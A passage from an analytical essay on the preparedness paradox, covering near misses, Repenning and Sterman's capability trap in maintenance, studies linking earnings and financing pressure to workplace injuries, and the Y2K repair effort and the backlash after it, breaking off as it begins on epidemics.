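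Reassurance also seems to be common after actual storms. In 2019, researchers surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida while Hurricane Dorian was threatening them. Dorian never made landfall in the state, and when the researchers surveyed 255 of the households again, people said they had become less worried about flooding. Some of that change is relief that the storm had gone. People who are worried in September also don't necessarily prepare by the following June, so the survey does not show whether the near miss made them less likely to evacuate next time.

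Near misses can give prevention too much credit as well as too little. If luck kept the river low, residents who say the levee worked are crediting a levee that the flood hardly tested. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. A manager who skipped a safety check and avoided an accident by luck can then look as competent as one who had a sound design.

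Leaders may be able to change this. According to ScienceBlog, researchers examined problems recorded during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that the organization was more likely to recognize near misses, rather than treating them as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. Leaders may have talked more about safety when engineers were already watching for problems, so the leaders' emphasis may not explain all of the improvement.

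### From imagined decisions to careers and budgets

Most of these studies, like the governor experiment described earlier, used vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations), so they are a poor guide to how often real experts keep quiet. For example, we can't infer from the 0.69-point gap between public and anonymous warnings in the virus study whether fear of blame suppresses one warning in ten or one in a hundred.

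The error could be in either direction. Nobody in the virus study could lose a job or a research grant, so participants may have been braver than experts who could. Other people's reactions may be milder in real situations than in hypothetical ones, since Reinhardt found in *Imagining Worse than Reality* that imaginary hurricanes provoked stronger reactions than actual ones. The policymakers and AI researchers at least knew how people in their professions treat colleagues who turn out to be wrong, but their answers still measure their fear of criticism rather than how much they would actually receive.

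Researchers could use hurricanes to measure how false alarms affect officials' careers. A storm's final turn is close to random, so they could compare officials who ordered evacuations before a storm struck with officials who ordered them before a similar storm turned away. If the second group lost their jobs more often, that would mean they were being punished for bad luck.

Real budget decisions differ from the vignettes even more. Participants in the virus study were told to assume that the vaccine would prevent all the harm, and they did not have to take the $10 billion from schools or hospitals. A finance minister would have to do that, and would hear from people who doubted both the 5% figure and the vaccine. Many of those doubts would be reasonable, so a refusal to pay would not by itself be evidence of outcome bias or fear of blame.

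The road-salting experiment most resembles managing a budget, because students made repeated decisions and could win a few dollars for doing well. But they found out after every decision whether the road had frozen, and had 60 chances to learn how far to trust the advice. A government that stockpiles vaccine might wait decades for an epidemic to test the decision, and would have to renew the budget many times before then.

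## Studies of companies: why fixing problems early earns little credit

Companies also neglect prevention, even when their own staff know what to fix. A factory manager should find it easier to learn the value of prevention than a government that stockpiles vaccine, because machines break down every month and the accounts show what the breakdowns cost. But at an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about the waste and how to stop it for eight years.

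In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), the MIT researchers Repenning and Sterman describe this case and try to explain the eight years. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors, and built a simulation model of what they saw.

### Two programs at one carmaker

Repenning and Sterman's most detailed evidence comes from an American carmaker's electronic components division. For *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), Repenning interviewed 56 people about two improvement programs there. One had been a great success and the other mostly a failure, although the same executive had led both.

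The successful program dealt with production. One product spent 18 days in the plant, and for 99.5% of that time nobody was doing anything useful to it. Supervisors had to keep every machine busy, so they held large stocks of half-finished parts in case a machine broke down. These stocks hid faults, because a machine could turn out many bad parts before anyone further down the line tried to use one. The executive made each plant measure its wasted time. Between 1988 and 1995, average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one, which freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of its five planned factories.

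The other program was meant to speed up the design of new products. Engineers had to learn new software and document their designs so that colleagues could reuse them, but their workload and deadlines stayed the same. To meet the deadlines, engineers on the pilot projects abandoned much of the new method. Managers blamed the failure on a lack of discipline, while engineers said they never had time to follow the method.

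The results probably differed partly because the programs took different amounts of time to pay off. Changes on a production line can show results within months, but changes in product development take years. A leader of the design program imagined the division head telling the company's president that profits had missed their target because of a process that would not be fully in use for five years.

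The study is limited because Repenning deliberately picked extreme cases and interviewed people after the programs had ended, when they knew how each had turned out. It also had few figures on the design program, so the evidence that the program failed is largely participants' opinions.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap", a cycle in which urgent work crowds out improvement and the lack of improvement creates more urgent work. A plant's output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on the plant's capability, which is how much usable work each hour yields. Capability grows slowly through maintenance, training and better methods, and declines without them. Moving an hour from maintenance to production therefore raises output the same day, while the machines take months to deteriorate.

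The numbers in this example are invented. A crew has 1,000 working hours a month. It spends 800 on production and 200 on maintenance, and makes 10 parts per hour of production, or 8,000 a month. Wear reduces hourly output by 10% each month, and every 100 hours of maintenance raises it by half a part from the next month on, so output holds steady. One manager then cuts maintenance to 100 hours, while another, at an identical plant, raises it to 300.

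| Month | Parts made with 100 hours of maintenance | With 200 hours | With 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 8,550 | 8,000 | 7,350 |
| 3 | 8,145 | 8,000 | 7,665 |
| 4 | 7,781 | 8,000 | 7,949 |
| 5 | 7,452 | 8,000 | 8,204 |
| 6 | 7,157 | 8,000 | 8,433 |
| 12 | 5,912 | 8,000 | 9,402 |

If the company reviews its managers after six months, the one who cut maintenance will have made 48,085 parts, slightly more than the 48,000 the plant would have made with no change. The one who invested will have made 46,600. The investing manager's total moves ahead in the seventh month, but by then the other manager may have moved to a bigger plant.

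At first, the manager who cut maintenance could go back to 200 hours of it a month. But suppose head office insists on 8,000 parts in the fourth month, when each hour of production yields only about 8.6. The crew then needs 925 hours of production, which leaves 75 for maintenance. In the fifth month it needs 981 hours. In the sixth it can't make 8,000 parts even if it does no maintenance. Restoring maintenance would mean missing the target by more, so each month the manager has a stronger reason to put it off.

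Defects are also easier to see than their causes. Faulty parts pile up on the factory floor and get in the way, while the worn tool that made them is inside a machine. Repenning and Sterman add that reworking the parts has a predictable result and saves material the company has already paid for, whereas a search for the cause may find nothing.

### Why managers blame the workers

Repenning and Sterman argue that when output falls for lack of maintenance, managers often decide that people are not working hard enough. A manager who knew the real cause might ask head office to accept a few bad months.

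In their example, a plant needs six more hours of productive work from each person every week, and the manager demands more effort. Workers find two of the hours by taking shorter breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work, which they don't tell the manager about. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that workers had been wasting six hours a week, when they had been wasting two. Months later, capability declines, output falls again, and the manager thinks the workers have gone back to slacking.

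Something similar happened when a prototype fell behind schedule and a boss made the project manager call in every hour until the prototype worked. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took time from solving the problem. But the team soon solved it, so the boss had good reason to think the calls had helped.

Pressure also makes people hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's faults would be discovered first. This makes the trap worse than the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, where the employer at least understands that a bonus for output will draw effort away from maintenance.

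### Rewards for solving crises

An engineer who tests a part early may have nothing to show for it but an uneventful launch, while one who skips the test may get to solve a crisis in front of senior managers. This can affect who gets promoted even if nobody causes a crisis on purpose. If a company promotes people for rescuing projects, rescuers will gradually fill its senior jobs, and Repenning and Sterman expect them to favor people like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that the company's culture "rewards the heroes" and described advancing that way.

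This part of their argument rests on anecdotes. They did not count promotions or compare careers, and the remark in their title came from one employee, whom they call an engineer in 2001 and a manager in 2002. One promotion in their own research is evidence against it. After production times fell, the carmaker put the executive responsible in charge of the whole division. The plants had measured the improvement, so it was easy to credit.

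A company could test the claim by checking its personnel records to see whether managers who rescued troubled projects were promoted faster than managers whose equally difficult projects ran smoothly.

### Two companies that accepted the dip

In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry. Yet its plants were out of action more often, because its mechanics spent so much time on breakdowns. A team at the company turned a simulation of the problem into a role-playing game. Players ran a plant and could get through the bad months and see the recovery in a few hours.

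Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the team's maintenance program by the end of 1993, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Du Pont did not assign plants to the program at random, so those that joined may have had keener managers.

One member of the team predicted that once problems became rare, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts then weakened the program despite its success. Because the cuts were not specific to the program, they don't necessarily mean the company thought it was no longer needed.

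BP's Lima refinery began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. By the refinery's own figures, the program created $43 million of value a year and cost $320,000.

BP still put the refinery up for sale in 1996, then announced plans to close it because no buyer had offered enough. In 1998 another company agreed to buy it for $215 million and keep it open. Repenning and Sterman present this as a reward for the improvements, though they don't show how much the improvements influenced the buyer.

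### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Case studies can't show how common such neglect is, and companies rarely publish what they spend on maintenance or safety. Injury records, an indirect measure, can show whether safety gets worse when managers badly need money or output, but not whether anyone gets credit for preventing injuries.

A company's share price can fall sharply when it misses a profit forecast. eBay's fell 22% when its quarterly earnings were a penny below what analysts expected, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared US firms that met or just beat forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, "just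 beat" meant by no more than two cents, and the data covered more than 35,000 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms between 2002 and 2011.

About one worker in 24 suffered a recorded injury or illness at the firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. For a firm with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more cases a year. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, the rate was between 5% and 15% higher at the firms that met or just beat forecasts.

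The extra injuries at firms that just reached forecasts may come from what those firms did to reach them. If a rush of orders had raised both profits and injuries, firms that comfortably beat forecasts should also have had more injuries. The comparison group also includes firms that narrowly missed, which had presumably been under much the same pressure. Among firms that just reached forecasts, injuries were higher when output per worker was higher and when the firm had cut discretionary spending. Discretionary spending covers much more than safety, so the evidence that these firms cut safety budgets is indirect.

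A shortage of money seems to have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that when a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year. Badly run firms might have both more debt and more injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety:

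- In 2004, Congress let firms bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In the financial crisis, firms with a lot of debt coming due found it hard to borrow again.
- When oil prices rose, oil companies had more cash for their other businesses.

Injuries fell where firms gained cash and rose where they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by about 8% to 12%. The individual tests have weaknesses. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces, and in the crisis test, injury rates in the two groups had been moving differently before the crisis began. But a real effect is the most likely explanation, because any other cause would have to produce the same pattern in all three cases. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also found that safety got worse when creditors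 gained power over a firm that had broken the terms of its loans.

Extra money does not improve safety if production has also become more valuable. Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied American metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022). When metal prices rose, so did injuries and safety violations, presumably because each hour spent on safety now cost the mine more in lost output. When a price change gave a mine extra cash without making its own production more valuable, injuries fell.

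### Why disaster comes only occasionally

If neglecting capability is so harmful, it is puzzling that so many firms do it and prosper. Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, cite a survey in which 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. They also cite several studies in which firms that managed their earnings did better than others. They reconcile these findings with a model in which capability, C, changes at the rate

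dC/dt = ρe − C/τ

Here e is the effort a firm puts into building capability, ρ is how productive that effort is, and τ is how long capability lasts on average. The firm puts the rest of its effort into earning revenue now. Without outside shocks, the share that goes to revenue is

u = β × (C ÷ C*)^(1 − γ)

up to a maximum of 1. C* is the best long-run level of capability and β is the best long-run share for revenue, which is one half in the simulations. The last term, γ, measures how hard managers try to keep revenue steady. If it is below 1, they respond to a loss of capability by rebuilding. If it is above 1, they respond by putting even more effort into revenue.

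In a firm with γ at 1.5, managers put 62.5% of their effort into revenue when capability falls to 64% of its best level. The remaining 37.5% goes to capability, which needs only 32% to stop falling, so the firm recovers. If capability falls to 36%, only about 17% of effort goes to it, less than the 18% needed, so it keeps declining. The tipping point is at about 38%, but it rises to about 78% if γ is 1.8, so under more aggressive managers a much smaller loss of capability is enough to start this decline.

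In one simulation, a firm recovered from a 25% shock to revenue but collapsed after a 30% shock. A manager who had cut training in several mild recessions and seen the firm recover each time would have had no warning of the collapse. Each recovery would have seemed to justify deeper cuts in the next recession, much as a near miss can persuade people that they were safe.

Studying only successful firms can also be misleading. Among the most aggressive firms in the simulations, the survivors were disproportionately those that had been lucky with demand. Their steady revenue and above-average returns might lead an observer to copy them.

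*Making the Numbers?* doesn't test its model on actual firms, and its simulated managers never change their approach as trouble grows, though real managers might. The paper suggests judging managers both on their results and on a senior person's assessment of the capability they have built. Its example is General Electric under Jack Welch, but the evidence that this worked there is mostly Welch's own account.

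### Where early repair pays

Firms have the most reason to fix problems early when neglect quickly costs them money. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that among firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts, injury rates were about 6% lower in highly unionized industries than in less unionized ones. Unions negotiate safety rules, and workers can report dangers to them.

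Insurance also helps. Injury rates at these firms were nearly 5% lower in states where employers pay high premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured employees. Premiums averaged $3.48 per $100 of payroll in California and $0.88 in North Dakota, and a firm's premium depends partly on its own safety record. Suppose a plant with a $25 million payroll neglects a machine, and the resulting injuries raise its premium by 20%. At those average rates, the increase would cost $174,000 a year in California and $44,000 in North Dakota. A $100,000 repair would pay for itself within a year in California but take more than two years in North Dakota.

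A good safety record can also help a firm win customers. Governments may refuse to give contracts to companies with poor safety records, and firms that relied more on government contracts had fewer injuries when they were trying to meet forecasts. But customers' concern is not always enough to make firms safe. Airline passengers care a lot about safety, yet Cohn and Wardlaw cite research finding that airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have serious accidents.

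Regulators' inspections reduce injuries, but apparently not by much. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the estimated effect of an inspection that ends in a penalty is smaller than the 5.6% change they found for debt.

Investors can encourage or discourage workplace safety. They punish firms for missing earnings forecasts, but *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which safety improved in the two years after private equity firms took companies off the stock market. The new owners no longer had to meet analysts' forecasts, and they probably wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

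Preventing a problem can save a company money without earning anyone credit. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, very roughly, that each injury costs a firm about $99,000. Much of this seems to come from the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work, and the rest probably comes from lost production and higher insurance costs. A manager who spends $50,000 to prevent an injury may save the firm money, but the $50,000 appears in this year's budget, while the savings are spread over many years and across other people's budgets.

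Insurance premiums and contract rules work best for accidents that happen often. An insurer can tell a plant with ten injuries a year from one with twenty. A refinery likely to explode once in fifty years is harder to assess, because most years pass without an explosion whether or not anyone maintains it. An AI company whose feared accident has never happened would be just as hard to assess. Lawsuits after a disaster can cost far more than the repair would have, but the manager who postponed the repair may have left by then.

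In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Less than ten years earlier, BP had seen at the Lima refinery how much early repair could save.

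## The year 2000 computer problem and the backlash after it

Companies and governments sometimes pay heavily to prevent a failure they have never had. In the late 1990s, they spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing computers that might misread the year 2000, a problem called Y2K or the millennium bug. Only minor problems occurred on January 1, 2000, and within days critics were calling the work a waste of money.

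### How two digits cause an error

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. Suppose a customer opened a bank account in 1999 and the bank's computer works out the age of the account in 2000:

- With four-digit years: 2000 − 1999 = 1 year
- With two-digit years: 00 − 99 = −99 years

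The computer therefore treats the account as if it will open 99 years in the future. Depending on the rest of the program, the computer might reject the account, or it might ignore the minus sign and pay 99 years of interest. At 5% a year, that would turn $1,000 into about $125,000.

Leap years caused a separate problem. A year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, as 2000 is. Martyn Thomas, in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), points out that programmers who thought every fourth year was a leap year got 2000 right by accident. Some who knew that years ending in 00 are usually not leap years, but didn't know the rule about 400, got it wrong. Thomas led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, so he knew the repairs well but also had a stake in defending them.

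### Finding and repairing the fault

A few early mistakes revealed the problem. In 1992, for example, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, received an invitation to join a class for four-year-olds because the records gave her year of birth as 88.

Organizations could test for the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant the following year, the computers did not recognize the date and shut down the reactor.

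The most thorough repair was to rewrite every date with a four-digit year. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits but changed the program to treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The bank's computer would then get the right answer of one year, but the program would fail again in 2020. Many organizations replaced their old systems instead.

Repairs became much cheaper as programmers developed tools to automate them. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998. According to Thomas, it instead fell to a few pennies within a few years.

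No single authority ran the work. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the problem in April 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*, and its chairman, Stephen Horn, later graded federal agencies on their progress. In February 1998, President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate agencies and industries. Britain created an agency, Action 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which started in February 1999 with United Nations backing and World Bank money, helped governments share what they had learned. Auditors may have had as much influence as any of these bodies. By 1997, most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve a company's accounts without proof that its essential systems would work.

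### What the work cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected several estimates. Koskinen gave a lower worldwide figure in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
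| Commerce Department | US government and business | $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consulting firm | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
| Koskinen | World | $200 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Only the federal figure comes close to a count of actual spending. Koskinen got his figure by doubling the Commerce Department's figure, because he thought the United States probably accounted for about half of the total.

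The estimates also differ because organizations had no common rules about what to include. Koskinen said that many companies replaced old systems that they would have replaced within two or three years anyway. If a company bought a $10 million system three years early, a survey might have counted the full $10 million, although the real cost of Y2K was three years' interest on that money, or about $1.6 million at 5%.

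### Failures before and after midnight

Some computers failed before 2000 began because they processed future dates. In the last days of December 1999, card machines that the bank HSBC supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards, because the machines checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers said they lost $5 million in sales as a result.

After midnight, a video store in New York State charged a customer a late fee of $91,250, which is $2.50 a day for 100 years. Cash registers malfunctioned in about 200 Godiva chocolate shops. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

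The most serious failure Thomas describes was in a British system for screening pregnant women for Down's syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the computer program at nine hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and the program classed some high-risk women as low-risk, so they did not get further tests. The error was discovered after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

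The full number of failures is unknown. The Senate committee noted that companies had no reason to publicize theirs, and an employee at a financial firm told Scientific American, in *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, that admitting a failure would attract lawyers. Some published lists may also overstate the damage. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, while the only nuclear failures on the Senate committee's list of American failures are minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven plants.

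### The backlash

The backlash began within days of the new year. On January 2, 2000, *Apocalypse Not*, a commentary on the technology site Slashdot, accepted that the bugs were real but called the problems "wildly exaggerated". By January 6, the New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000), was answering people who said that computer consultants had invented the bug to make money.

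The Los Angeles Times article *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions* reported the most specific charge, IDC's estimate that the United States had wasted $31 billion to $41 billion. Bruce McConnell, the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, told the newspaper: "Now we're in the phase of no good deed goes unpunished."

IDC based its estimate of the waste on a comparison with what other countries had spent and the problems they had. In *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000), Leon Kappelman, a Y2K expert at the University of North Texas, replied that about 25% of computing projects deliver nothing, and that $41 billion was less than that share of IDC's estimate of worldwide spending. But the $41 billion was American waste, so it should be compared with American spending. The waste was between 23% and 31% of the $134 billion IDC estimated for the United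 States, which is about the same as Kappelman's figure for computing projects in general.

Congress took up the question on January 27, at a hearing titled "did the world overreact, and what did we learn?" Representative Constance Morella asked why a snowstorm that week had caused more trouble than Y2K. Government Executive's *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem* (2000) reports that Horn acknowledged critics were questioning the cost but insisted that the money had been well spent. He argued, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), that private companies had also paid for repairs, and their boards would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars.

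The general public did not join the backlash at first. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports a poll from just before the new year, and CBS News' *Poll* reports one from just after it. In 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K.

| Poll | More favorable answer | Less favorable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, December 28, 1999 | Warnings were a necessary precaution: 59% | Warnings were an unnecessary overreaction: 38% |
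| CBS News, January 2, 2000 | Time and effort prevented problems: 63% | Problems were not serious to begin with: 32% |
| YouGov, January 2024 | A serious problem, effectively managed: 14% | An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources: 68% |

The three questions differ, and the youngest people in YouGov's sample were about five in 1999, so the table does not measure how many people changed their minds. But wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between 2000 and 2024.

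People may have forgotten the precautions, which is how the preparedness paradox arises. In January 2000, about a quarter of Americans told CBS News that they had stocked up on food or water, but in a 2024 YouGov poll, only 7% remembered their families stockpiling supplies. By then, Y2K had been a joke for years. Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, describes how relief turned to derision in January 2000 and people began calling Y2K a hoax. Even so, more of the YouGov respondents approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

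### Countries and small firms that did little

The skeptics' best evidence comes from countries and organizations that did little to prepare. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted and that most organizations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it, an approach called "fix on failure". Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travelers to avoid the country around the new year. Italy had few problems, as did small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

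Quiggin deserves credit for predicting in 1999, along with a few other skeptics, that even unprepared countries would be fine, while 70% of Americans in Gallup's poll thought major problems were likely abroad. The Senate committee, which defended the spending, admitted that the low level of disruption in other countries was "somewhat surprising".

However, Italy did more than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes IDC figures that put spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion in Italy and $34 billion in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how much technology a country had, and spending per line was $97 in Italy and $195 in the United States. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because Americans started earlier. Italy also had some failures. Court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, and the central court in Bari accidentally erased its data for 1999.

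Defenders say that latecomers benefited from work done elsewhere. Koskinen's favorite example was elevators. Engineers feared that elevators would stop, and tested them for about a year before concluding that they were safe. A country that started late could skip those tests and use cheaper repair tools and free fixes from software companies. Koskinen added that many countries relied less on old custom-built systems and more on standard software, and that power and telephone networks in poorer countries often had no digital controls to fail.

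Quiggin finds this unconvincing for Italy, which had plenty of computers. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, did not wait and copy others too. Many Australian organizations with ordinary software probably could have. But a large bank with millions of lines of its own code could not use someone else's fixes, and if every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy. Italy's experience shows that the last to start could get by while spending little, but not what would have happened if nobody had started.

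The experience of small firms is stronger evidence for Quiggin. The Senate committee listed malfunctions in the finance, personnel or production systems of more than 15% of small businesses in France, though it could not verify this. If the figure is right, many small firms had failures and coped with them, which is how fix on failure should work.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was clear before 2000. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. But the lack of failures could have been luck. If failures were independent and the expected number in 1999 was two, there was a 14% chance of seeing none that year, and about four would still have been expected in 2000. Four critical failures would not have caused a general collapse,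 so the argument still counts against predictions of one. It is much less useful to a bank deciding whether to repair its own computers.

### Which repairs were necessary

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin supports vigorous repair of critical systems, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services. They disagree mainly about how many systems were critical.

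Repairs were clearly necessary where a test had shown that an important system would stop, and where repairing it afterward would take too long. Koskinen said Los Angeles County expected that, without repairs, about 60% of its systems would have failed and it would have been unable to pay staff or benefits. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have prevented its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. According to the Slate article *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, one American state deliberately left three computers unrepaired, and they shut down when they reached January 1, 2000. Those three might have been easy to restart, but federal agencies had needed about four years to repair their computers.

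Other repairs were a reasonable bet. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million on Y2K, and the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) estimated that a failure of its main systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper estimate, the work was worthwhile if the chance of failure without it was above 10%.

Fix on failure also requires someone to notice the failure. The video store's clerk saw at once that $91,250 was absurd and canceled the charge. Nobody noticed anything odd in the Down's syndrome results until it was too late for some of the women to act on correct ones. Quiggin would have reserved advance repairs for a few systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. The screening program didn't have to run continuously, but it needed advance repair because its mistakes were hard to see and impossible to undo.

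The clearest excess was in the search for faulty embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as elevators and fax machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted that 2% to 3% of them would fail. By the end of 1999, tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Koskinen thought the world had at least 30 billion such chips, which means the expected number of failures fell from at least 600 million to about 300,000. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, about 10% used dates, and about 4% of those, or roughly three controllers, had a fault.

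Nobody knew this at the start, so the first tests were worth doing. Kraft treated all its controllers as critical, because a fault could leave food undercooked. But some organizations went on checking equipment long after they had good reason to stop. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, recalls that official advice extended to microwave ovens. Thomas says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy new models. IDC's estimate of waste included $2.7 billion for employees who spent the new year weekend in command centers with nothing to do.

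### Why organizations spent too much

A manager who neglects maintenance may have left before anything breaks, but everyone knew when the millennium bug would take effect and whom to blame. Quiggin argues that this encouraged overspending. Anyone who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little thanks for the savings and a great deal of blame for a breakdown. Recommending that every system be checked was safe whether or not the checks were needed, because a quiet new year would look like success. In Fishman and Klunover's model, politicians may likewise do too much prevention when nobody can tell whether it was needed.

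Koskinen defended the spending but described the same incentive. He said that after a major failure, no executive could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." This weakens Horn's argument that companies would not have wasted their own money, because their managers had good reasons to waste some of it.

Lawsuits made the incentive stronger. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily over negligence, worried most about Y2K. Doubters had little influence even inside government. Australia's Treasury called for calm and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

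Once the date had passed, few people in charge wanted to know how much of the money had been necessary. Quiggin complains that Australia's official account of its program was 17 pages long and made no attempt to compare costs with benefits. *A precautionary tale* (2002) also found notably little discussion of whether the spending was justified. The most common response was that the money had been worth spending "just to be on the safe side".

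### Budgets, careers and trust in warnings

There is more evidence of the backlash in what people said than in budgets. At the January 2000 hearing, officials expected federal spending on computers to hold up, because agencies had postponed other projects to work on Y2K. Harris Miller, the president of a computer industry association, predicted a "floodtide" of new systems in *Statement of Harris N. Miller* (2000). These were forecasts, and his association's members stood to profit. Later spending would be hard to use as evidence of a backlash, because technology shares began to crash in March 2000 and many companies cut their budgets for reasons unrelated to Y2K.

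Koskinen's career does not seem to have suffered. He became city administrator of Washington, D.C., later that year and eventually ran the Internal Revenue Service. Ordinary programmers were rewarded less. One told Uenuma that his company had rewarded a five-year project with lunch and a pen. Skeptics fared no better, according to Quiggin, who sums up their experience as "vindication, but no credit".

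Y2K became an argument against other warnings. Thomas says people cite it as a reason to ignore experts on subjects such as climate change. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), Quiggin writes that climate skeptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K effort until the new year, then immediately began citing it as a false alarm. The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, started doing so on January 15, 2000. These skeptics already doubted the climate warnings, so Y2K probably gave them an example to cite rather than a reason to doubt. Neither Thomas nor Quiggin measured whether the example persuaded anyone else.

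### What made Y2K unusual

Most prevention is harder to organize than the Y2K repairs were. The deadline was fixed, so nobody could put the work off for another year, and the results came in before most of the people responsible had changed jobs. The fault was also known, and engineers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. A health minister can't test in the same way whether hospitals are ready for an epidemic in the next decade.

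Y2K had no untreated comparison group. Italy and the small firms are poor substitutes, because they used different systems and benefited from other people's repairs. An aluminum company accidentally provided a better comparison. At the end of 1996, a leap-year error shut down one of its plants and damaged equipment. The company warned a sister plant in Tasmania that ran the same software, and staff there overrode the computer by hand in time. This is good evidence that the warning prevented a damaging failure, but it covers only one fault at two plants.

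Some older computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and on January 19, 2038, the count will become too large for them to store. Organizations will then have another chance to find out how much damage repairs prevent, if they choose some unimportant machines at random and leave them unrepaired.

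## Epidemics and vaccination: prevention later called unnecessary

Health officials have prepared several times for an epidemic that then did little harm, and critics have called the preparations a waste. The harm was small for a different reason in each of these three cases.

| | Why there was little harm | The main complaint afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, United States, 1976 | The virus stopped spreading before anyone got the vaccine | The vaccine hurt people and prevented almost nothing |
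| H1N1 flu, worldwide, 2009 | The virus spread but was milder than feared | Governments bought far too much vaccine |
| COVID-19, Germany, spring 2020 | Testing, restrictions and caution slowed a dangerous virus | The government closed shops for no reason |

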